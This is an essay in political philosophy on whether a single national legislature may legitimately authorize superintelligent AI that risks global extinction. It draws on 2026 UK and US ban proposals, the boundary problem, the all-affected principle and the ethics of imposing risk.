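# Can one national legislature legitimately authorize a technology that puts the whole world at risk?

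## What is at issue when one parliament votes on a risk to the whole world?

Legislatures often decide whether to allow dangerous activities, such as running nuclear power stations or laboratories that handle lethal viruses. An accident at one of these sites would mostly kill people whom the legislature represents. A few technologies are different because a failure could kill people in every country. Whether one national legislature has the right to approve such a technology is a question for democratic theory and the ethics of risk, and partly for international law. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, has made it a practical question as well. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, but several companies are trying to. Some of the field's leading researchers regard it as a possible cause of human extinction, and in 2026 members of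 the British Parliament and the United States Congress proposed laws to forbid it.

An authorization is a public decision that makes lawful an activity that would otherwise be forbidden or unregulated. A building permit is an authorization, as would be an Act of Parliament repealing a ban on superintelligence. A decision is legal if it follows the rules of a given national or international legal system, so it can be legal under a country's constitution but illegal under a treaty the country has joined. A decision is legitimate if the decision-maker has the moral right to make it. Before women could vote, parliaments could legally determine women's legal status, but few people today would say they had a full moral right to do so. Social scientists sometimes use "legitimacy" to mean that a population accepts its rulers, which a survey can establish. That is a separate matter, because a government's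 popularity doesn't determine whether it has the moral right to do a particular thing.

### Why a national vote is normally enough

For most purposes, an elected parliament can claim legitimacy for what it decides about its own people. People in a country disagree about what the law should be but have to live under the same one, and settling the disagreement by equal votes is fairer than letting one faction impose its view. Members who pass a bad law live under it themselves. Voters can remove them, and their successors can repeal it. The losing side has some reason to accept the result, since it had the same share in the decision as everybody else and may win next time. Children and many resident foreigners have no vote, but they live among people who do, and parents and employers would soon complain to a politician who ignored their safety.

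The argument depends on a rough match between the people who vote and the people who bear the consequences, and on the chance to correct mistakes. The match is never perfect, since a tariff or a change in interest rates can hurt people abroad, but hardly anyone concludes that a parliament must poll the world before it sets a tariff. A project that might kill everyone on Earth is a much more extreme case, because nearly all the possible victims live in other countries and no later parliament could reverse an extinction.

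Some arithmetic gives the size of the mismatch. Suppose that a country has 4% of the world's 8.2 billion people, which is close to the share of the United States, and that its legislature approves a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected toll, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million.

The country has 328 million people, so about 3.3 million of these expected deaths are at home. The other 79 million or so are among foreigners, who had no vote.

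The figure is an average over many imagined gambles. In any single one, either nobody dies or 8.2 billion people do. Citizens and foreigners run the same 1% risk, but 328 million people have representatives in the chamber and almost 7.9 billion do not. Even if every member voted in favor, with the support of every voter, 96% of the people at risk would have had no part in the decision.

The mismatch can also distort the decision. Suppose the legislators care only about their own citizens, as voters often expect, and the project is expected to save 5 million lives at home through medical advances. They would find it worthwhile, since it would cause 3.3 million expected deaths at home. But it would cause 82 million worldwide, so it would also have to save some 77 million lives abroad to make up for them. It might, since a cure discovered in one country can spread to others, and the calculation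 does not prove that a national legislature will always choose badly. But a legislature that answers to only 4% of the people at risk has an incentive to ignore the harm to the other 96%. Other legislatures would have the same incentive, and a country that claims the right to approve such a project can hardly deny that right to others. If ten countries each approved one, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and a citizen of any of those countries would have had a vote on only one of the ten projects.

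The 1% figure is illustrative, and it is lower than many that politicians now quote. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger cited reviews of expert opinion that put the probability of an existential catastrophe between 5% and 20%. He added that even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry. Lord Markham, a Conservative who disagreed with him on policy, also spoke of serious people who put the risk at about 10%. At 10%, the expected death toll in the example rises to 820 million. These estimates are judgments, because there are no past cases to count, and a reader who finds them far too high can use a smaller number. At one in 10,000, the expected deaths abroad are still about 787,000, and 96% of the people at risk still had no vote.

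### Whose public has to agree?

The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence makes public approval a condition for lifting the ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. According to Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed by the time of the Lords debate.

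The signatories did not specify which public they meant. If they meant the public of the country where the developer works, 60% support in the example country would be enough, which is 2.4% of humankind. If they meant the public of every country, a single unwilling population could keep the ban in force for everyone. If they meant a majority of humankind, India and China would supply more than a third of the people whose opinion counted. The signatories also did not say whether buy-in should be measured by opinion poll, referendum or a vote of elected representatives. A short text that seeks many signatures has good reason to leave these questions open, but the answers determine whether a vote in one legislature could ever satisfy the condition.

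The Lords debate came close to this question but did not address it directly. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of the world's nations have ratified, as evidence that states can reach such agreements in bad times. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but unachievable in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House, so she thought Britain would have to act on its own. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought it unenforceable. Markham argued that controls work only if everyone follows them, and that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though these need large facilities that others can observe. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide and that the first to build it would probably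 win everything, so he feared a one-sided moratorium more than development in the West.

Replying for the government, Baroness Lloyd of Effra agreed that AI has effects across borders and called international collaboration essential, but she did not commit the government to a moratorium. An answer in the Lords the following week, reproduced by Westminster Brief, begins "AI risks do not respect national borders". Supporters and opponents of a ban thus agreed that the risks cross borders, and argued mainly about whether other countries would also show restraint.

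In this exchange, people abroad came up as partners to persuade or rivals to fear. Whether they are owed a say in what Britain or America permits is a separate question. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and by that standard they plainly are. Markham's argument does not address this. If a one-sided ban is reckless because a hostile state may win the race, Britain has a reason to worry about the ban, but that alone does not give it a right to endanger Brazilians. Brazilians too may be safer if a Western country wins, but they have had no chance to accept or reject that claim about their interests.

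### Who decides at present

No legislature has yet authorized superintelligence, and none has needed to, because developing it is lawful by default. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, no Act of Congress requires a company to get permission before it trains a more capable system, so the companies choose what to build and when. The executive branch holds most of what public control there is. It can bargain with the companies over testing and release, and it can use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as export controls.

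No foreign government has a formal say in these decisions. Other governments can set conditions for products sold in their own markets, as the European Union does, but such rules do not stop a company from training a system in Texas. The closest thing to foreign scrutiny is the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models, including American ones, for dangerous capabilities. It can warn a company about a model but cannot refuse permission to build one. Lloyd told the Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 models. According to Parallel Parliament's record, Tarassenko noted that this testing depends on voluntary agreements with the companies, and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones noted that the institute has only advisory powers.

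A person in Nairobi is arguably no worse off under a vote of Congress than under a decision by a company's board, because they have no say in either. But a vote would let the company say that it acts with democratic approval, and the dispute is over whether one electorate's approval is worth anything to people outside it.

### What the British and American bills offer other countries

Two proposals would replace the present default with a prohibition. Perrigo (2026) reported on both in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on 8 September 2026, the day the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British one. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's text comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI. Its *UK ASI Draft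 Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it an offence, punishable by up to life in prison, for anyone in the United Kingdom to intentionally work to develop a superintelligent system or to recklessly risk developing one. Deploying or operating such a system would also be an offence. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. An intention to produce benefits would not be a defence to a charge of intentional development.

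Section 38 limits the offences to activities that take place at least in substantial part in the United Kingdom, so a company that did all the work abroad would commit none. The drafters rely on diplomacy for the rest of the world. The home secretary "must seek to secure" an agreement on a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to induce countries outside the agreement to join. Britain would also have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting at least once every six months, and the home secretary would report to Parliament annually on progress. Because diplomacy might fail, the government would have to plan for somebody abroad building the system anyway.

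Even the draft's definition of superintelligence refers to Britain. A system counts if it can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can neutralize or get round the country's armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) includes an exchange of 26 January 2026 in which the Lords heard that the meaning of the term and the feasibility of such a system are both still under debate. In practice, a system that could overwhelm the British state could probably overwhelm most others, so people abroad would also benefit from the ban, but only incidentally. A system that could defeat a much weaker state but not Britain would fall outside the definition.

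The American proposal is broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an official summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, treats a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. That is a lower bar than far exceeding human ability. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would ban developing and deploying such systems, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also pause advanced AI development generally until a new federal agency has set rules and a review process. Abroad, the United States would pursue agreements, coordination with allies and measures such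 as export controls to try to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

So both proposals would impose a ban at home and try to spread it abroad. Other governments would be invited to join and perhaps pressured if they declined. Neither the British draft nor the American summary provides for consulting those governments before the home ban ends.

Neither proposal is law, and the British one has made little progress. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, published the day the bill was introduced, that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Stan reports that they asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.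 The government holds that the bill is not the right approach.

A bill of this type is unlikely to become law without government support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce, very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principle, was due on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) had the bill twelfth in a list of 28 for that day, and Parallel Parliament considers private members' bills unlikely to progress unless they are high on the list. The bill apparently never got its second-reading debate. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate scheduled for 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber. UK Parliament also did not list the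 bill for 4 December.

### What lifting a ban would mean for everyone else

Suppose Parliament had passed the bill, and some years later researchers convinced a majority of its members that superintelligence had become safe enough to build. The draft does not specify how the ban could end, so Parliament could repeal it like any other Act. In the American proposal, the general pause on advanced AI would end once the federal agency had its rules and review process in place. An American regulator would then decide which systems may go ahead. Congress would presumably have to pass another Act to lift the ban on superintelligence itself.

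A British repeal would be legal under domestic law. If the diplomatic effort had meanwhile produced a treaty, Britain might have to withdraw from it first. If there had been talks but no treaty, other governments would have no promise to hold Britain to, even if some had restrained their own developers at Britain's request. The United Kingdom has a little under 1% of the world's population, so if the system that Parliament permitted carried the 1% risk of the earlier example, roughly 700,000 of the 82 million expected deaths would be British.

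A defender of the repeal could reply that foreigners had no vote on the ban either, and nobody complained, so a parliament that may forbid something alone may also permit it alone. This is correct as a description of legal powers. But the two decisions look morally different, because people ordinarily need no one's permission to refrain from endangering others. A householder can decide not to store explosives in the cellar without consulting the neighbors, but they will want a hearing if the householder decides to store them.

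The comparison holds only if refraining is harmless, which opponents of a ban deny. They may point to diseases that superintelligence would have cured, or argue, as Markham does, that a ban hands the lead to someone more reckless. If they are right, a ban also endangers people abroad, and a parliament that votes for one is deciding on their behalf too. That would weaken the special objection to lifting a ban and give people in other countries a stake in the vote whichever way it went.

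## Do people in other countries have a claim to take part?

People abroad can have a great deal at stake in a vote without having a right to take part in it. Political theorists disagree about when having a stake gives someone a claim to take part, and their disagreement starts from a puzzle about how any electorate gets its members.

### Why a vote cannot decide who votes

Suppose that Congress called a referendum to decide whether foreigners should vote on a bill to permit superintelligence. Someone would first have to decide who could vote in the referendum. Limiting it to Americans would assume that foreigners have no say, while opening it to everyone on Earth would assume that they do. Holding another referendum to decide who votes in this one would raise the same difficulty, and so would every referendum after that. A bounded democracy apparently "cannot be democratic all the way down",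 as Miller puts it in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020). The political theorist Frederick Whelan discussed this regress at length in 1983, and it is now known as the boundary problem.

The choice of who votes can change the result. A vote on whether Northern Ireland should belong to the United Kingdom could come out differently in Northern Ireland, on the whole island of Ireland and in the United Kingdom as a whole. A unionist and an Irish nationalist can both believe in majority rule and still disagree about which of these populations should decide.

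Some theorists conclude that democratic principles can't determine who should be in an electorate, so we have to take existing peoples as given. The philosopher Robert Goodin objects in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that if this were right, a country where one person in a thousand could vote would be no less democratic than one with universal suffrage, and the campaigners for women's votes would have been wrong to appeal to democracy.

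### The all-affected principle, step by step

The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the all-affected principle its usual modern form in 1970, when he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. The idea is much older. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) quotes a maxim from the emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best general one available, but he recognized that it could support giving foreigners a vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to his country.

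In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), Goodin took seriously the possibility that people in other countries have a claim to take part. He starts from the ordinary practice of having people who share a territory vote together. In a later essay, "Proximity Principle, Adieu" (2024), he accepts that this once made sense, because neighbors dealt with each other more often than with strangers, on more matters and with deeper effects. But on that reasoning, territory matters only as a sign of whose interests are connected. If people on two sides of a border now affect each other just as much, the reason for giving neighbors a shared vote applies to them too.

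The all-affected principle has to cover everyone whom a decision could possibly affect, although the obvious reading of "affected" covers only the people it actually affects. Suppose that a council must route a road through either village A or village B. On the obvious reading, only the residents of the village it chooses should have voted. Nobody could then draw up the list of voters until after the vote, and the result might depend on who was on the list. Goodin calls this reading incoherent, and Lagerspetz (2015), a critic of the principle, agrees in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. The sensible answer is that both villages should vote, since either could end up with the road.

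This changes little with two villages, but someone chose to put only those two routes on the agenda. The council could instead have run the road through village C or spent the money on vaccines in Malawi. Goodin therefore includes everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". A rich country's legislature could spend its budget on almost anything, so nearly everyone alive would have a claim to take part in its decisions. Goodin accepts that, in principle, virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything, but he doesn't think this is feasible. According to a 2021 summary of the article on the blog Knowledge Should Be Free, his fallback is an agreed body of international law under which people whose interests suffer would receive compensation.

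Lagerspetz replies that if Goodin is right, the principle can't do what made it attractive, which was to draw boundaries between electorates, because it implies there should be none. The principle also doesn't identify a second-best electorate. If humankind can't vote on the road, it doesn't follow that the nation should decide instead of the two villages.

Goodin and Lagerspetz also disagree about whether including people who have no stake does any harm. Goodin argues that such people, if they vote purely on their interests, will vote at random, so their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz answers that people without a stake often vote on old prejudices or on a dislike of how others live. Even random votes don't reliably cancel out. If a million indifferent people each toss a coin, one side ends up ahead by about 800 votes on average, and a thousand villagers with a stake who all voted the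 same way would still lose about one time in six.

### Law, coercion and bounded peoples

The main rival, the all-subjected principle, is narrower. It entitles people to a say in a decision only if the resulting laws bind or coerce them. Laws backed by threats shape a person's whole life, and a vote gives some protection against domination by lawmakers. Olympe de Gouges, an early feminist, appealed to this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature.

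This seems to limit the electorate to people within the border, but Goodin points out that states increasingly apply their criminal law to foreigners abroad, such as those who plan terrorist attacks or forge the currency. He thinks those foreigners should then have a vote, at least on those laws. Miller disagrees, arguing that an American law against something a person in Peru will never do has no effect on how that person lives. Where a state's law does reach too far, he would rather the state withdrew it than gave foreigners a vote.

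Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, reaches a more radical conclusion in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Border Coercion*. He argues that a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces, including the foreigners it keeps out by force, so border controls are legitimate only if both citizens and foreigners can take part in making the laws behind them. Miller has replied that shutting someone out of one country only prevents a particular action and isn't coercion in the relevant sense. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, instead disputes that coercion always needs the consent or participation of the person coerced. She points out that she can legitimately have the police keep a stranger out of her apartment without first giving the stranger a vote. She also asks why coercion should be special when a decision can ruin someone's options without threatening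 them.

The argument from coercion has an odd result when applied to superintelligence. A law that lets a British company build a dangerous system doesn't order anybody abroad to do anything, but efforts to enforce a ban in other countries might. A Brazilian engineer could then have a claim to take part when Britain tries to stop her from building superintelligence, but not when Britain permits a project that could kill her. This makes it hard to believe that coercion is all that matters.

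Miller's own approach starts from what a people needs to govern itself. Its members should have roughly equal influence. A single vote can't give them that, because the losers usually get nothing, but over many votes the losers on one issue can win on others, as long as the same people keep deciding together and no fixed majority always prevails. Members also need enough solidarity to obey laws they voted against. Existing states often meet these conditions, but a worldwide electorate might not. People outside are normally entitled to due consideration of their interests but not to a vote, just as job candidates don't sit on the selection committee, however much its decision matters to them.

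But Miller thinks we should ask which subjects a democratic body may decide, as well as whom it includes and where its decisions apply. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and the people of Oxford still live in a democracy. When two populations' interests are so intertwined that neither can act without seriously affecting the other, he suggests that it may be right to merge them into one democratic body. In other cases, the decision may belong to a higher-level body. So a reader can accept his defense of bounded peoples and still doubt that one people may decide on a risk to the whole world.

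### Who says who is affected?

Karlsson Schaffer, in *The boundaries of transnational democracy* (2012), raises two objections to the logic of the all-affected principle. First, people disagree about what it means to be affected. Any answer rests on a theory of interests, and choosing between those theories is itself a political matter. A religious conservative may feel harmed by a neighboring country's marriage laws, while a liberal will deny that this is the relevant kind of harm. Second, the principle is circular. Deciding who belongs to the electorate also affects people, so the principle requires everyone affected to take part in that decision too, which again raises the question of who is affected. Karlsson Schaffer adds that the principle would be hard to apply, since it would require either a new electorate for every issue or communities so sealed off that their decisions had no effects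 outside.

The political theorist Benjamin Boudou offers a reply in *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle*, where he distinguishes interests, which he ties to needs, from wants. Basic interests such as security, health and education come first, which would put the people whose safety is at stake ahead of the offended conservative. Boudou also denies that the principle requires a global electorate. Existing institutions could gradually give outsiders a voice, and unelected representatives might do better than a worldwide franchise. He thinks self-determination should mean freedom from domination, not from all interference, so it is compatible with listening to foreigners.

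Ranking interests answers the first objection well, at least where the stakes are very high or very low. It is less helpful against the circularity objection, because somebody still has to decide which interests are basic. Karlsson Schaffer had considered a similar proposal, that the test should be an effect on basic human rights, and rejected it because people disagree about those rights too.

### A tax cut, a reactor and a project that could kill everyone

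Suppose a country cuts taxes on its own manufacturers and foreign exporters lose sales. Under the all-affected principle, the exporters, their workers and everyone who might have benefited if the government had spent the money all have a claim to vote on the cut. The all-subjected principle gives them no vote, because the tax law doesn't bind or coerce them, and this seems the better answer. The exporters can look for other customers, and their own parliament can respond with a tax cut of its own. Boudou's ranking would put most of these losses low, although a town that depends on a single factory may have something more basic at stake.

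A reactor two kilometers from a border is a harder case for the all-subjected principle. A family just across the border may be in far more danger than a citizen who lives 500 kilometers inside the country, but only the citizen has a vote. Supporters of the all-affected principle often use this example. Miller replies that it doesn't prove their principle, because other principles can also account for it. A government that failed to give the family's safety due consideration would wrong them even if they had no right to vote. Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, diagnoses the wrong in some such cases as inequality rather than exclusion. If so, two countries that each built a reactor near their shared border might have less to complain about than a weak country that had to put up with a strong neighbor's. The example also shows how vague "affected" can be.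 Whoever defines the danger zone also decides who gets a say, and the size of that zone depends on the wind, the reactor's design and how small a risk is worth counting.

A project that could kill everyone endangers people everywhere. It differs from other projects with global effects because extinction would be equally fatal for everyone. Fung and Gray discuss a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire cools the planet by firing sulfur into the atmosphere from Texas. Everyone is affected, but some places get a milder climate and others get worse storms, so people would still argue about whose losses count for more.

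Several of the usual objections don't apply when the whole world is at risk. We don't need a disputed theory of interests to know that people have an interest in staying alive. The electorate would be the same for every such project, and no unaffected voters could outvote the people with a stake. Lagerspetz asks why votes that rest on interests should be equal, and recalls that Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Equal votes are much easier to justify when everyone's life is at stake. Miller's selection committee is also a poor comparison. It excludes the candidates because they would be biased, but here there is no impartial committee, since the legislators could die in the catastrophe too, and their country may expect most of the profits if it doesn't happen.

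Even the circularity is less of a problem when a project could kill everyone. A decision to let one country rule on the project could also lead to everyone's death, and so could a decision about who makes that decision. The regress never ends, but the all-affected principle gives the same electorate at each stage. This shows only that the principle is consistent in such a case, so a person who rejects it at the first stage has no reason to accept it at the second.

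One remaining difficulty is that everyone faces the same harm from the project, but the gamble is better for some people than for others. A dying patient in Boston might gladly accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy child in Lagos has decades to lose and may get the cure late. A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes the project could kill everyone, which its backers may deny. A developer who puts the risk at zero will describe the decision as ordinary industrial policy. If the developer's own legislature settles that dispute, it also settles whether foreigners have a claim, and the boundary problem returns. Goodin's word "possible" doesn't help much, because almost any activity has some imaginable path to disaster. There would have to be a threshold for taking a risk seriously, and people outside the country would have good reason to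 want a say in setting it.

The case also poses a problem for every kind of majority vote. Miller's account of equal influence depends on there being further votes, and there would be none after an extinction. People outvoted in a global vote on the project would have no more chance to reverse it than people outvoted in a national one. Whether any majority may expose the rest to such a risk is a question about the ethics of risk as much as about democracy.

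### Six things a claim could be a claim to

Valentini suggests separating the question of who should make a decision from how they should make it. She thinks decision-makers should consider the interests of those affected in nearly all political decisions, but that this doesn't settle who votes. People abroad might have any of several claims, and the arguments support some much better than others.

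| Form of say | What people abroad would get | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Being counted | The legislature weighs the harm to them | Miller and Valentini, for most decisions |
| Being informed | They learn of the plan and its dangers in time to respond | Lagerspetz, as one form of a right to be heard |
| Being heard | They can put their case to the people who decide | Lagerspetz, for anyone significantly affected; Miller, on some occasions |
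| Voting | Their votes help to determine the result | Goodin, for everyone; Abizadeh, for foreigners whom border laws coerce |
| Holding a veto | The project needs their agreement | None of these arguments by itself |
| Being compensated | They receive payment for harm | Goodin, as a fallback |

The easiest claim to defend is that the legislature should count the harms and benefits to people in other countries. That alone would change a good deal, since nearly all the expected deaths in the earlier example were abroad. But the legislators would do the counting themselves, and they would have an incentive to find that the risk was small or that the benefits abroad were large.

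Giving people abroad information and a hearing would be a partial remedy, because they could then challenge the figures. Lagerspetz, who rejects the all-affected principle in its full form, still accepts that people whose lives a decision significantly affects normally have a right to be heard. A hearing can be a mere formality, but Lacey's *Transnationally affected interests and multilateral decision-making* describes a way to give it some force within the European Union. An assembly of perhaps 200 citizens from different countries could send a "notice of concern" to a national parliament that seemed to be ignoring interests elsewhere, and the parliament would have to give a reasoned reply. The assembly could publicly censure the parliament if the reply was unsatisfactory, but it could not block the decision.

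Only Goodin's argument implies that everyone in the world should have a vote. For most decisions, that seems like a reason to doubt the argument, but it is much less strange for a project that could kill everyone. A worldwide vote might still protect people badly. Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarize, points out that a minority such as the Navajo in the United States may be too small to defend its interests by voting. Similarly, Brazilians are less than 3% of humankind and could easily lose a worldwide vote on their own survival.

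A claim to an equal say is not a claim to a veto, although a veto would protect people in other countries better. Someone with an equal say has one vote among billions, while someone with a veto can overrule everyone else, including people who would die without a cure that the project might bring. Justinian's maxim that what touches all must be approved by all can be read as requiring unanimity, but the modern arguments for participation don't support that requirement. To justify a veto, one would have to argue separately that nobody may put a person's life at risk without that person's agreement.

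Compensation works best for losses like those of the exporters, which money can largely make up for. It can also help the family near the reactor if an accident destroys their house but doesn't kill them. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A country could pay people in advance for bearing the risk, perhaps with a share of the profits, but it would then be buying their agreement, and they would have to be free to refuse.

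These forms can also come one after another. Goodin, in *Global democracy* (2010), notes that the vote came late in the history of democracy within states, after limits on rulers' arbitrary power and ways of holding rulers accountable to others. People who think a worldwide vote is a fantasy may still have reason to demand global equivalents of those earlier steps.

### Can an unelected government speak for its people?

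In practice, people abroad would mostly have to press these claims through their governments, many of which don't hold free elections. China's government, for example, speaks for about 17% of the world's population.

Lagerspetz holds that people participate through representatives only if they can authorize those representatives. On this view, an unelected government's part in a decision does not count as participation by its people. Unelected governments should still have a hearing. If only elected governments had one, Chinese citizens would lose protection against foreign risks because they already lack a free vote at home, even though their lives are worth as much as anyone else's.

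Goodin's discussion of guardians suggests that an unelected government may represent its population better on some questions than on others. We let guardians act for children and people with severe mental illness, who can't always act for themselves. This works tolerably well when the guardian knows what is in their interest and has the will to pursue it. An autocrat can be fairly sure that the population wants to stay alive, and would die in the same catastrophe, so an unelected government may be an adequate guardian on the bare question of survival. It is much less trustworthy when it has something to gain. A ruler might accept a dangerous project abroad in return for weapons, investment or help in staying in power, while the population bore the risk and got none of the reward.

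An unelected government's objection may deserve more weight than its consent, because consenting gives up a protection that belongs to its people, who never authorized it to do so. A government that objects is trying to protect people from a danger, and any good reasons it gives are valid whoever gives them. But the objection may be dishonest. A government that is secretly building the same technology has a motive to denounce a rival's project as unsafe, so other countries would need some way to check its claims.

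People might also go around their governments. Fung and Gray describe Terry Macdonald's argument that in mining and other global industries, governments are often more beholden to the companies than to their own citizens. Macdonald thinks the residents of affected communities may then bypass the government and help regulate the companies directly. Exiles, scientists or campaign groups could do something similar for people at risk from a foreign project, and Boudou is open to such self-appointed spokespeople. They can add information and arguments that a government would rather suppress, which makes them useful at a hearing. But they have no more authorization than an autocrat does, so they can't accept a risk on a population's behalf.

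## May a majority in one country expose others to a chance of catastrophe?

People endanger one another every day without asking permission. A driver who turns into a street slightly raises the chance that a child playing there will die, and few parents think the driver needed their permission. Other risks plainly require permission. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passengers whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Sane passengers would refuse, and a driver who jumped without asking would wrong them even if the taxi landed safely.

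Suppose three passengers in a car vote on whether to jump it over a gap, and two vote in favor. The outvoted passenger at least had a chance to argue and vote, but a cyclist on the far side, whom the car may hit, did not. People abroad are in the cyclist's position when a parliament approves a project that could kill everyone. If the parliament has the right to endanger them, something other than its vote must justify it.

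### If every risk needed consent

The simplest rule is that nobody may put a person at risk without that person's actual agreement. This rule would give people abroad the veto that arguments about voting could not justify, but it would also forbid almost everything else. Every car journey slightly endangers everyone near the road, so a driver would need the agreement of every resident and visitor, including infants, who can't agree to anything. A single refusal would stop the trip. The people who would breathe the smoke could in turn stop the neighbor who refused from heating a house with coal. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004).

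This is the paralysis objection, and it also troubles people who think in terms of rights. If I have a right that you don't kill me, it seems natural to add a right that you don't raise my chance of dying. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder notes that an unqualified right of this kind would drastically restrict freedom, but a theory of rights can hardly ignore risk altogether.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with the obvious fix of letting the right lapse when the probability of harm is small enough. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Because it sets no minimum for certain harms, it has no principled place to set one for merely possible ones. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, still found "notorious puzzles" here and proposed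 rethinking what a risk is.

The paralysis objection defeats a right against every risk, but people could still have a right against large risks, and a 1% chance of death is large. Hansson reports that the usual limits of concern for lethal risks are one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that people may accept these levels without being right to do so. Still, 1% is a thousand times one in 100,000, so we can be quite sure that the taxi driver is above the threshold even if we are unsure where it lies.

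Risk thresholds for individuals may also be too lenient when everyone would die together. A one-in-a-million risk to a single factory's neighbors will probably never kill anyone. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for one product. He doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

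### One gamble, two ways to share the gain

The other main views allow people to impose some risks without consent, but they disagree about which ones. Suppose the country with 328 million of the world's 8.2 billion people is again considering a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The project is also expected to yield cures that prevent 100 million early deaths, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. If the country keeps prices high abroad, 80 million of the people saved live there. If it shares the cures equally, about 4 million do, in proportion to its population.

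| | Cures mostly kept at home | Cures shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths prevented at home | 80 million | 4 million |
| Early deaths prevented abroad | 20 million | 96 million |
| A citizen's average chance of being saved | 24.4% | 1.2% |
| A foreigner's average chance of being saved | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Anyone's chance of dying in the catastrophe | 1% | 1% |

For simplicity, an early death from disease counts as exactly as bad as a death in the catastrophe.

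A government that weighs total expected costs and benefits would approve the project whether the cures are shared widely or stay mostly at home. In both cases, the project is expected to save 100 million lives and lose 82 million, a net gain of 18 million. If the cures stay mostly at home, however, citizens gain about 77 million lives on balance and foreigners lose about 59 million.

Hansson objects to this indifference. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country exceed the harm to health. Its neighbors bear all the health risk but receive a much smaller share of the economic benefits, and the standard calculation ignores this difference. He also points out a limit to the best argument for adding up harms and benefits, which is that it works in the long run. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, they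 will reliably save about 100 people a year, because there are enough accidents for chance to even out. The risk of a nuclear war, or of a project that might cause extinction, can't be averaged out in this way.

The verdict also depends on whether we count future people. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ of them could live on Earth. One percent of that is 100 trillion people, which would outweigh the benefit of any cure. But Häggström has come to see such figures as an impractical detour, since the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

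### Paying for the danger

Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with permission. He argues that they may sometimes cross it without permission if they pay for the damage afterwards, when asking beforehand is impossible or too costly. But he excludes acts that people would dread even if they were sure of being paid. Someone who hears "I may break your arm next month, and I'll give you $2,000 if I do" will spend the month afraid. Some injuries can't be compensated at all, so allowing them only if the victim is compensated amounts to forbidding them.

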